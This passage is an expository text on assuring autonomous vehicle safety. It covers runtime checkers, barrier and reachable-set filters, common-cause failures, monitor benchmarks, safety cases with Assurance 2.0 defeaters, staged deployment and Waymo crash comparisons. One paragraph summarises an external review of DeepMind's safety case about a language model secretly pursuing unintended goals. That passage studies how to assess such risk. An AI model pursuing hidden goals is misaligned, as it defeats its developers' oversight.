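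The checker should also govern the decision to return to normal operation, requiring a sustained safe reading before the shuttle moves off, as it does when the shuttle re-enters its operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues list the possible transitions between autonomous and non-autonomous operation, and say that a system should never start operating autonomously while outside its domain. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a remote operator who has taken over must confirm before the vehicle regains control.

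### Rules, filters and learned monitors

The simplest checks are explicit rules, such as a minimum following distance. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of such rules for cars, assumes that the vehicle in front may brake hard and that the one behind reacts late and brakes more gently. Leaving out any acceleration during the reaction time, the required gap is

*v*ᵣρ + *v*ᵣ²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*),

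where *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the reaction time, and *b* and *B* are the gentle and hard braking rates. If the shuttle follows a car at 6 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², it must stay at least 5.25 metres behind.

A safety filter can adjust a command instead of simply rejecting it. One type uses a barrier function *h*, which engineers choose so that *h* is zero or more in every state they count as safe. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

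d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

For the shuttle, *h* could be the distance *d* to a pedestrian minus the braking distance, *h* = *d* − *v*²/8, ignoring the reaction time. With α = 1 per second, the condition limits the acceleration *a* to

*a* ≤ 4(*h*/*v* − 1).

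At 6 m/s, with her 20 metres away, the limit is 6.3 m/s², so the filter changes nothing. At 10 metres it requires gentle braking of about 0.3 m/s², and at 4.5 metres it requires full braking at 4 m/s². But if she first appears 3 metres ahead, *h* is already negative and the condition requires braking at 5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can supply. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies only to situations that start inside the safe set.

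Another type of filter uses reachable sets. It calculates every state that a command could lead to, given any movements other people might make, and accepts the command only if the fallback could keep the shuttle safe starting from every one of those states. The condition is *R*(*x*, *u*) ⊆ *S*, where *R*(*x*, *u*) is the set of states that command *u* can lead to from state *x*, and *S* is the set of states from which the fallback works.

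Developers train a learned monitor to produce a risk score, using examples of driving that did and did not lead to a collision. Engineers choose the score at which the monitor intervenes. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can trigger a fallback in the same way.

The checks differ in what they need to know:

| Check | What it must know about the surroundings |
|---|---|
| Following-distance rule | Distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and how hard it can brake |
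| Barrier filter | Position and movement of each hazard, and how the shuttle responds to its brakes |
| Reachable-set filter | The same, plus how fast people can move and which areas the sensors cannot see |
| Learned monitor | Nothing explicit, but its inputs must resemble the training examples |

### When both channels fail together

Suppose the shuttle's main channel fails on 10⁻³ of demands, ten times the target, and the checker misses 10% of those failures. The combined failure probability is then 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, which meets the target.

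Engineers could estimate that 10% by sending the checker a wrong "drive on" command on a representative sample of demands and counting how often it accepts. Applying the figure to the main channel's real failures assumes they are no harder to catch than the test commands.

Now let 5% of demands fall in low visibility, where the main channel fails at a rate of 10⁻² and the checker misses half of all wrong commands. If both averages stay the same, the figures for the other 95% of demands must be

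main channel: (10⁻³ − 0.05 × 10⁻²) / 0.95 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁴

checker: (0.1 − 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.95 ≈ 0.079.

The combined failure probability is therefore

0.05 × 10⁻² × 0.5 + 0.95 × 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.079 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

The fleet would miss almost three yields a year instead of one, and about 86% of those misses would happen in low visibility. Anyone who tested the channels separately would find the same averages as before and conclude that the shuttle met its target.

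This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason. If *m* and *c* are the miss rates of the main channel and the checker in each condition, the combined rate is the product of their averages plus their covariance, which is positive when both do badly in the same conditions. The figure of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ still assumes that the two miss independently within each condition. If the checker misses every pedestrian that the main channel misses, the combined rate is 10⁻³ and the checker gives no benefit.

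*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) advises engineers not to assume independence and to base estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible. For the shuttle, engineers would measure how often the checker misses the main channel's actual failures. Half of those failures happen in low visibility, so the checker misses 29% of them. The rate of undetected failures is therefore the main channel's failure rate multiplied by 29% instead of 10%.

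The operator could also suspend the service in low visibility. The combined failure rate on the remaining demands would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵, well within the target. Engineers could instead give the checker a sensor that works better in fog, such as radar. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests using a different type of input data and a separate computer to make the two channels more independent.

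### How well monitors perform

Cheng and colleagues tested monitors on Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulator. They used a highway scenario in which other cars cut in and an intersection with crossing traffic. Their own monitor is a small network that reads the messages passing between Apollo's modules and predicts whether a collision will occur within three seconds. They compared it with RSS, with a rule based on the time to collision, and with SelfOracle, which flags camera images that a network reconstructs poorly. They set each monitor's threshold to target false alarms on 5% or 1% of safe frames. The table gives the percentage of dangerous frames each monitor recognised:

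| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Intersection, 5% | Intersection, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 1.6 |
| RSS | 31.8 | 10.8 | 26.9 | 10.3 |
| SelfOracle | 30.6 | 8.3 | 52.5 | 23.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues' monitor | 47.0 | 17.6 | 76.3 | 54.3 |

The new monitor took only 6.26 milliseconds per prediction. At the 5% setting, when Cheng and colleagues required three consecutive alarms, it warned of the collisions it detected an average of 2.3 seconds ahead on the highway and 2.5 seconds ahead at the intersection. They acknowledge that the three-second horizon does not guarantee enough time to react.

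False alarms are a serious problem. The data contain roughly 20 frames per second, so a 5% false alarm rate means about one false alarm per second. On the highway, about four in five of the frames the monitor flagged were false alarms, even though a quarter of the test scenarios ended in a collision. Requiring ten consecutive alarms makes false ones less likely, but it cut the share of highway collisions detected from 81.3% to 34.7%.

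In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms per unit of driving time, which is more useful to an operator. They trained monitors for four end-to-end planners and tested them on 50 minutes of recorded traffic. An episode counted as a collision if the planned path came within a metre of another road user. The best monitor caught 34% to 54% of these episodes, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. The recording was too short to measure a rate suitable for deployment, such as one false alarm an hour.

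Monitors were also connected to the brakes in simulated emergencies. Without a monitor, one planner crashed in 63.9% of runs. The best monitor reduced this to 23.7%, and a simple rule that checked for overlapping paths reduced it to 33.3%. The best monitor cut collisions with stationary obstacles from 36.6% to 0.6%, but collisions with vehicles approaching head-on fell only from 85.2% to 55.6%, probably partly because a car that has stopped is still in the oncoming vehicle's path. Most of these runs would have ended in a crash without a monitor, so they provide little evidence of how often the monitor would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

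*Dual Stress* (2026) reports a higher success rate for a simulated vehicle. The experimenters reran 85 scenarios in which the monitor had raised an alarm, this time braking fully from the moment of the alarm, and the vehicle avoided the collision in 82. They had not yet tested braking at moments without an alarm. If that prevented nearly as many collisions, the success would be due to the braking itself rather than the timing of the alarms.

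Tests on real vehicles are at an earlier stage. In a car park, Aslam and colleagues drove a Volkswagen towards a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera model detected a truck while the lidar model recognised no vehicle, and this disagreement triggered an emergency stop. Another monitor stopped the car for a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data. These demonstrations provide no detection or false-alarm rates. The design also includes a simpler way to perceive the road by grouping lidar points into shapes, but the switch to it was not tested.

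### What false alarms cost

The main channel fails on ten of the fleet's 10,000 yearly demands, and under the original assumptions the checker catches nine of those failures. One missed yield in ten ends in a collision, so the checker prevents 0.9 collisions a year. But if it also stops the shuttle on 0.1% of the 990,000 approaches that do not require yielding, it causes 990 needless stops a year, or 110 for every failure it catches. If one hard stop in 1,000 injures a standing passenger, the checker causes about as many injuries as it prevents, though a fall is usually less serious than being hit by a shuttle.

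An assessor needs to know the denominators of false-alarm rates to compare them. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines alarms that predict when drivers will take over from driver-assistance systems. At one setting, the alarm caught 57.1% of takeovers, and its false-alarm rate was 5.3% counted by short intervals and 10.0% counted by longer windows of driving. Neither rate is per hour. For the shuttle, the assessor should ask for needless stops per approach and per hour.

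The checker could reduce disruption by first slowing the shuttle and braking hard only if the danger persists. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes several complete driving channels and an arbiter that chooses among them, so the vehicle can often continue its journey when one channel looks unsafe. In numerical case studies, this design was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more often. However, the assessor has more channels to examine, and the channels may share a weakness.

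### Where stopping is not safe

Stopping is the shuttle's obvious fallback, but how safe it is depends on where the shuttle stops. Stopping before the crossing protects the pedestrian. If the shuttle is already halfway across, clearing the crossing slowly may be safer than blocking it and forcing people to walk around the shuttle into traffic.

A car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway can stop in about nine seconds by braking at 4 m/s², but it then becomes a stationary obstacle in fast traffic. Reaching a safe place may mean driving another two kilometres, which takes two minutes at 60 km/h. The fallback must detect lanes and other vehicles throughout that time, which makes it more like the main channel, although it was meant to be simpler.

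An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying and bring it to a suitable landing place. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that a storm blows out to sea, beyond contact with its base. Landing immediately might be sensible over a field, but at sea it could mean losing the drone. They also mention satellites, which enter a "safe mode" when something goes wrong, turning their solar panels to the sun and their antennas to the ground while they wait for commands. A submersible that has gone too deep can simply rise to its permitted depth.

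Kabir and Papadopoulos, in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, show how a system can choose between continuing, reorganising and stopping. In their example, three factory robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. If one robot's drill breaks, a model of each robot's remaining abilities determines whether the robots can swap tasks. If no arrangement works, production stops. The model gave the expected answers in six hypothetical cases, but each answer was based on whether the robots could finish the product. A shuttle would also need a way to determine whether the new arrangement was safe.

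### A person as the fallback

Engineers often make a person the fallback, but people take control too slowly for many emergencies. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over. At 6 m/s, the shuttle travels 210 metres in that time, so neither a human driver nor a remote operator could take over in time to avoid a pedestrian 8 metres away. An operator could still decide whether a stopped shuttle should set off again.

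Handing control to a person also creates difficulties that longer warnings would not remove. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs their intervention, and they lose skill when they seldom drive. Handovers also tend to happen in unusually hard situations. A person who misunderstands what the system is doing may override a safe decision. If it is unclear whether the person or the system has control, both may act or neither may act.

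Attentive drivers also make mistakes. *REACT* (2025) compares drivers with a collision-warning system in 16 trials, in which the system responded within about 35 to 50 milliseconds. In one type of scenario, drivers reacted to harmless situations and failed to act in dangerous ones. Sixteen trials are too few to establish an error rate, but an assessor should still estimate the human's misses and false alarms as carefully as the software's.

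### How much assurance a checker can carry

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to put most of the assurance effort into the checker. Engineers can verify a short braking rule by established methods, and they don't have to repeat that verification when they retrain the main channel. If the checker reliably catches 90% of failures, they need to demonstrate a failure probability of only 10⁻³ for the main channel, which takes 2,995 failure-free demands instead of 29,956.

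The reduction in testing disappears if engineers have to establish the 90% by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses no more than 10% of failures, they would need to see it catch 29 in a row. A main channel that fails once in 1,000 demands takes about 29,000 demands to produce 29 failures, almost as many as the original test. Engineers could create failures artificially, but those may be easier to catch than real ones. The argument therefore depends on analysing the checker, particularly on showing that it does not share the main channel's weaknesses.

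Perception errors are the hardest of these weaknesses to avoid, because a checker, like a planner, can react only to what the sensors and software detect. In Xiong and colleagues' recorded traffic, 11% to 21% of collisions involved an object the planner had not detected. At a fixed false-alarm rate, one of their monitors was less likely to catch these collisions than the others. RSS also depends on perception. Cheng and colleagues ran it on the car's own estimates of where other vehicles were, and suggest that errors in those estimates contributed to its poor results.

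The separate distance sensor suggested earlier as a safeguard avoids some of this dependence, because it does not need to classify an object in the shuttle's path as a pedestrian. But it may then stop the shuttle for a plastic bag, and it will not stop for a person at the kerb until she steps out, when it may be too late. Predicting that she will step out again requires sophisticated perception.

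For the parked van, the most useful check is a speed limit based on how far ahead of the shuttle a hidden person could appear. The checker can apply this limit without detecting whether anyone is behind the van. It can hold the shuttle to the safe speed calculated earlier, 6.2 m/s for 8 metres on a dry road, whatever the main channel proposes. This still relies on measuring the blocked view and the road's grip correctly, but both are easier to measure than the position of a pedestrian no sensor can see.

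## Building and challenging the safety case

Holding the shuttle to a safe speed beside a parked van deals with one hazard. Before the shuttle carries passengers, someone has to judge whether that measure, the test results, the proofs and the hazard analysis are good enough together. The developer usually presents them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. An independent assessor then looks for mistakes in it.

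### Claims, evidence, argument and context

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "the shuttle fails to yield on at most one demand in 10,000". Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument explains why the evidence supports narrow claims and why those support broader ones, up to a single top claim. A safety case also states its context, such as the route and the software version, because a claim may be true in only some contexts.

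Mistakes often enter in the step from evidence to claim. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with American aircraft in the Second World War. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This seemed a good reason to armour the fuselage, but nobody had inspected the planes that crashed. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised armouring the engines.

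Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend stating a measurement separately from the conclusion it is supposed to support. "Reviewers saw no missed yields in 29,956 test demands" is a measurement. To conclude that the shuttle meets its target, the developer must also show that the demands resembled those in service, that their outcomes were independent and that the reviewers would have noticed a failure.

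### The York guidance

Researchers at the University of York have published two guides to building such an argument. One of them, SACE, covers the whole system and is the source of the hazard analysis used for the shuttle. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues split this into two claims, one about operation inside the stated domain and one about operation outside it.

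The claim about operation outside the domain is necessary because a shuttle can leave its domain without anyone intending it, for instance when fog thickens halfway along the route. If developers had to argue only about operation inside the domain, they could make the argument easier by narrowing the domain, even though the shuttle would then spend more time outside it.

The developer argues that the shuttle deals adequately with every hazardous scenario when operating inside the domain. This requires a "safe operating concept", which specifies how the shuttle must behave to avoid harm, including its speed near anything that blocks its view. The argument then moves through the design, from the vehicle down to its subsystems. At each level, the developer either gives evidence that the design meets a safety requirement or passes the requirement down to the next level, or does both. The developer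 must also show how the design manages any hazardous failures that could occur at that level.

Small black squares in the SACE diagrams mark places that need a separate argument about confidence. One marks the list of hazardous scenarios, because everything below it in the diagram depends on that list being complete.

The other guide, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers the learned component. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023), developers work through the guide's six stages as they build the component, and return to earlier stages as they learn more. The stages cover the component's role, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the trained model and its deployment in the larger system. For the shuttle's detector, the team would turn the duty to yield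 into requirements on performance and robustness, such as how soon the detector must find a child at dusk. They would then show that the training data include children at dusk and test the model on pictures not used in training.

AMLAS is for components that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it suits the detector but would not cover a planner trained by reinforcement learning. SACE also excludes some activities, including safety management once the system is in service.

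### A safety case for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle has passed its failure-free test and the developer submits a safety case. The top claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe at the crossings on its route, with at most 0.1 collisions a year from missed yields across the fleet. The context is the present route and traffic, a fixed software version and genuine sensor data. Five claims support it:

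| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The developer has found the dangerous decisions and set the right target | Hazard analysis, footage used to count demands, and simulations of how often a missed yield ends in a collision |
| Inside its domain, the shuttle fails to yield on at most one demand in 10,000 | 29,956 failure-free demands, which people judged from fixed cameras |
| Near a blocked view, the shuttle is always slow enough to stop | Proof that the checker enforces the speed limit, and braking tests on wet and dry roads |
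| Needless stops cause no more injuries than the operator allows | Logs of needless stops per approach and of falls among passengers |
| Outside its domain, the shuttle reaches a safe state and stays there | Tests of entering and leaving the domain, and of the fallback at different points on the route |

The weakest part of the safety case is the assumption that the mix of demands in the test matched the mix the shuttle will meet in service. Most of the top claim's numerical support comes from the failure-free test, which cannot show whether that assumption is true.

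### Four doubts

An independent assessor might start with the test demands in low visibility, which made up only 5% of the total, or about 1,500. If the true share on the route is 20%, the test record supports an upper limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ on the probability of failure per demand, four times the target, because all the shuttle's failures could occur in the condition that the developer tested least. A year of footage from the route would show the true share. If it is 20%, the developer needs about 4,500 more failure-free demands in low visibility to support the target.

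The assessor then discovers that the developer retrained the detector halfway through the test. The 14,978 demands since then support a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the earlier ones were run on a different detector. To replace them, the developer has to run another 14,978 failure-free demands on the final version. Arguing that the retraining changed nothing important would take less work, but this is hard to justify for a neural network.

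The speed limit is also open to question because it is based on a pedestrian becoming visible 8 metres ahead. A child walking close to the van's bumper might appear at 5 metres, and a shuttle travelling at 6.2 m/s would then hit her at about 4.8 m/s, even if the checker worked perfectly. The developer could measure the sightlines at each crossing, at a child's height and with vans parked there, and lower the limit where necessary.

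Finally, every test demand ended when the shuttle stopped, so nobody tested its decision to move off again, when someone may still be crossing. The developer would have to add this decision to the hazard analysis, test it and allocate part of the limit of 0.1 collisions a year to its failures.

None of these doubts shows that the shuttle is dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes a "rebutting" objection, which is a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, from an "undercutting" one, which only weakens the reason for believing the claim. The retraining undercuts the claim about missed yields, whereas footage of the shuttle repeatedly driving past people who were stepping out would rebut it.

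### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, which the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced, makes such objections part of the safety case. An assessor can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any claim, piece of evidence or step in the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that someone then investigates the doubt and either dismisses it or sharpens it into a "defeater", a specific objection with its own supporting argument. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on that claim, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported.

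If the investigation confirms the defeater, the developer has to change the argument and perhaps the system, for example by running more tests after the retraining or slowing the shuttle because of the short sightline. The developer may also accept a confirmed defeater as a residual risk if its likelihood and worst consequences are small enough, as might be the case for someone falling from a balcony onto the crossing. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the original claim stands, and the developer can keep the exchange on file in case someone raises the same concern later.

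Assurance 2.0 also requires the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The five claims in the table imply the top claim only if they cover every way the shuttle could cause unacceptable harm at a crossing, so the developer has to state that they do and defend that statement. The omitted decision to move off is a defeater for it. Bloomfield and Rushby insist on deduction because a step that only "strongly suggests" its conclusion may hide a safety flaw.

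Work on the safety case can stop when confidence in it is "indefeasible", meaning that the developer and assessor have considered all credible doubts and are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Small doubts may remain if somebody has identified them and shown that they do not matter.

This standard is a sensible aim but is hard to apply as a test, because it requires confidence about doubts that nobody has raised. Having no open defeaters does not show that the search for them was thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the standard is very demanding and that the best ways to find and manage defeaters still need evaluation.

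### Putting a number on confidence

Numbers are useful for judging whether a piece of evidence distinguishes a good system from a bad one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, from the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true with how likely it would be if *C* were false:

log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)].

The operator might cite a trial with 500 demands and no missed yields. A shuttle that exactly meets the target would have a 95% chance of this record, and one that fails ten times as often would have a 61% chance. The first chance is only about 1.6 times the second, so the trial does little to distinguish the two shuttles.

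Confidence in a whole safety case is much harder to calculate. If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the shuttle's five supporting claims, multiplying the figures gives 77%. Deleting the claim about needless stops raises the result to 81%, even though it makes the safety case worse. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this oddity. They check the logic first, a step that would rule out the deletion, and use the numbers only to compare arguments.

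Other methods have similar problems. Bloomfield and Rushby report that two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, altered the published examples for 12 ways of calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes another proposal, which is to report how many defeaters the developer has resolved out of the total. But this count ignores how serious each defeater is, so a developer could report 19 out of 20 resolved even if the remaining one is that they tested the wrong software.

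### Understand it or guard it

The calculations for aviation showed that testing alone cannot support the strictest targets, yet regulators do certify aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers understand how conventional flight software works, so even before testing begins they have good reason to expect few or no critical faults. Someone who is already 95% confident of this and then sees *n* hours without failure can expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours, far more than the test record alone would support.

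Confidence can then grow with the fleet. If the first year of service will involve 10⁵ flight hours, 10⁴ hours of testing may be enough to begin, and the first year's record helps to justify a second year of service. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible for developers to understand a learned detector well enough to have the prior confidence that bootstrapping requires. They conclude that developers should trust the detector as little as possible and guard it with something that engineers do understand. This works well for a drone that must stay within a block of airspace, because a conventional navigation system can recognise the boundary and conventional guidance can turn the drone back. On a road, the guard usually needs learned perception too, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems also need direct evidence about their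 learned parts.

Their argument has less force for the shuttle than for an aircraft. They say a failure rate of 10⁻³ needs weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ modest and 10⁻⁹ strong. The shuttle's target of 10⁻⁴ is near the weak end, where a long and careful test can provide most of the assurance needed.

### The case for operating records

An operating record has a serious advantage over analysis because it can include failures from causes nobody thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attribute disasters such as Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes at least partly to unanticipated interactions between components, in systems that engineers had believed they understood. A record also measures how the finished shuttle performs on the streets where it operates, without requiring any theory of how its network works.

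Engineers can also find and repair faults during service. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which these repairs make a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect.

However, early passengers bear more of the risk. For this reason, the safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, but he accepts it when developers have justified confidence beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that bootstrapping is ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable. For the shuttle, that means completing the test before carrying passengers.

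### The case for prescriptive standards

Aviation software has a good safety record, and its developers work to detailed standards. Such standards can preserve lessons from past accidents and hold every manufacturer to the same requirements. They also let an inspector check specific items without judging an argument that the manufacturer wrote to persuade. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take seriously the view that engineers would do more for safety by following highly prescriptive standards for their industry than by writing safety cases. The concession is notable because Alexander and Hawkins also helped write SACE.

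A good safety record does not show that software standards caused it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway point out that little is known about whether such standards "work", or even what that would mean. Careful engineers and thorough accident investigations might explain much of the record. Learned components have no comparable record.

### Where the three positions part

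All three positions rely on past performance. Supporters of statistical evidence extrapolate from the shuttle's own record, while supporters of standards extrapolate from earlier products built under the same rules. Bloomfield and Rushby accept extrapolation only when analysis gives reasons to expect the future to resemble the past.

In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving Cruise taxi, which then dragged her several yards. Probably no test set would have included pedestrians being thrown in front of a vehicle. Such omissions may not matter for the shuttle if conditions stay the same, because events too rare to appear in 29,956 demands are probably also too rare to break a target of 10⁻⁴. But an event could be far too frequent for a target of 10⁻⁹ and still never appear in that many demands.

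They also disagree about whether engineers can understand an opaque model well enough, and how much that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that researchers had begun to link groups of artificial neurons with concepts, but were still some way from what assurance needs. If engineers could explain in advance which pedestrians a detector would miss, the main reason for guarding it would weaken. Someone who relies on operating records does not need that explanation as long as conditions stay the same, but someone writing a standard needs part of it to know which development practices prevent misses.

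The shuttle's assessor can combine approaches. The test record can support the limit of 10⁻⁴, and an understood speed rule can cover the parked van, which may appear in too few test demands to measure. Existing standards still apply to the ordinary code.

### How well reviewers find flaws

The evidence that safety cases improve safety is poor. Habli and colleagues found that it consists mostly of literature reviews, interviews and detailed anecdotes. Controlled comparisons are scarce because no company wants to pay to assure the same product twice.

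The best-known objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. A developer who sets out to argue that a system is safe tends to collect evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown that keeping a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because people assumed that a type with 30 years of service must be safe.

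Defenders of safety cases have two replies. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argued in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that the same bias would affect anyone assessing documents under a standard, with or without a safety case. That seems right about assessors, but it does not answer the complaint about developers, who must argue for one side. The better reply is that someone with no stake in the product can at least find the gaps in a written argument.

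*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) provides some support for this, though the safety case concerned a language model, not a vehicle. Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outsiders used Assurance 2.0 to review the published argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They found that it never defined "severe harm", and that "internal deployment" might mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

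The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Their counterexample was the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Two reviewers weighed the evidence formally and found the exercise valuable, but they did not find its numerical results valuable.

The review shows that outsiders can find important gaps, but it doesn't show what share of the gaps they found, because nobody knew how many there were. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that most reviewers know much less about a system than its developers do, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage.

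Diemert and colleagues recruited 19 practitioners through their own professional networks and interviewed them. The most common ways of checking a safety case were peer review, defeaters and checklists, and the practitioners preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones. The interviews do not show how well these methods work.

Software can now also suggest defeaters, which are doubts about a safety case. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Human reviewers scored each part of a defeater from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable). A high score means that the doubt is well formed, but it may still be unfounded. The scores also do not measure how many real flaws the software missed.

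An assessor can roughly estimate how many flaws a review has missed by having two people work separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws in the shuttle's safety case, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If the second reviewer found half of all flaws, there are about 20, of which the two have found 16. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to notice the obvious flaws and overlook the same subtle ones.

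## Keeping the assessment valid after deployment

If two reviewers find 16 of an estimated 20 flaws in the safety case, about four remain when the shuttle starts carrying passengers. The route will also change, for example when a school opens nearby or a hedge grows across a sightline, and the developer will keep releasing new software. The operator therefore has to keep checking whether the assessor's conclusions still hold.

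### Expanding in stages

Starting with a small fleet limits the harm that an undiscovered flaw can do. Suppose the test was misleading and the shuttle fails on one demand in 1,000, ten times the target. The full fleet would miss about ten yields in its first year and cause about one collision. A tenth of the fleet running for three months would meet only 250 demands and have a 2.5% chance of a collision. But this trial would have only a 22% chance of producing a missed yield, so it would probably not reveal the flaw.

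Bootstrapping uses the record from each stage of deployment to justify the next. Salako and Muhammad report that Bishop and colleagues turned this into a deployment policy for self-driving cars. The policy is to use conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest justifiable probability that the system will operate without failing for a limited future period, and to expand the deployment as that probability rises.

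A simplified version works for the shuttle's speed-limit rule, which is short enough for engineers to verify. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the rule has no fault, and assumes nothing about how often it would fail if it had one. After *n* failure-free demands, the probability of a failure in the next *m* is at most the largest value, over every possible failure probability *q*, of

0.1[(1 − *q*)ⁿ − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

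If the next stage has as many demands as the whole record so far, the risk for that stage is 2.6%. If it has ten times as many, the risk is 7.3%. An operator who accepts a 3% risk per stage can double the total number of demands with each stage.

The same calculation would not suit the detector, because nobody could be 90% sure that a learned detector never misses anyone. The operator should instead choose stages by how much harm each could do if the failure rate were much higher than expected.

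### What to log

The operator should log every approach, including the uneventful ones, because a failure rate needs a denominator. Salako and Muhammad describe suitable records for a car's safety monitor. Adapted to the shuttle, each record would contain:

- the software version and configuration;
- synchronised sensor data, detailed enough to replay the approach;
- the conditions, such as visibility, speed and location;
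- the shuttle's decision;
- the correct decision, and whether reviewers observed or reconstructed it;
- the type of failure, if there was one.

Reviewers need to set the rule for the correct decision in advance, and the rule must not depend on the shuttle's own scores. Logging the data for such reviews is practicable. In an American trial of collision warnings, researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second alongside video, and analysts later labelled the weather, lighting and manoeuvres.

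As during testing, the operator also needs outside sources, such as fixed cameras and complaints. Reviewing a random tenth of the camera footage would cover only about 1,000 demands a year. Finding no failures in those would support an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻³ on the probability of failure per demand, which is 30 times the target. A separate detector could search all the footage for possible pedestrians, and people could then judge the cases it finds.

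### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has a far longer record than the shuttle could accumulate. Its own data from September 2026 cover 271 million miles and show 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research institute, made an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. From 2021 to 2024, the driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06 per million.

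At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 203 crashes, so the ratio is 64/203, or 0.32. The count is subject to chance, and 64 crashes is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of between 49 and 82. If we treat the human rate as exact, the ratio is between 0.24 and 0.40. Teoh and colleagues give 0.25 to 0.40.

That interval leaves out uncertainty about what counts as a crash, which matters more. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial impacts, while more than half of American crashes never reach the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Their published counts allow a comparison under other definitions:

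| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Ratio to human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| Those a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
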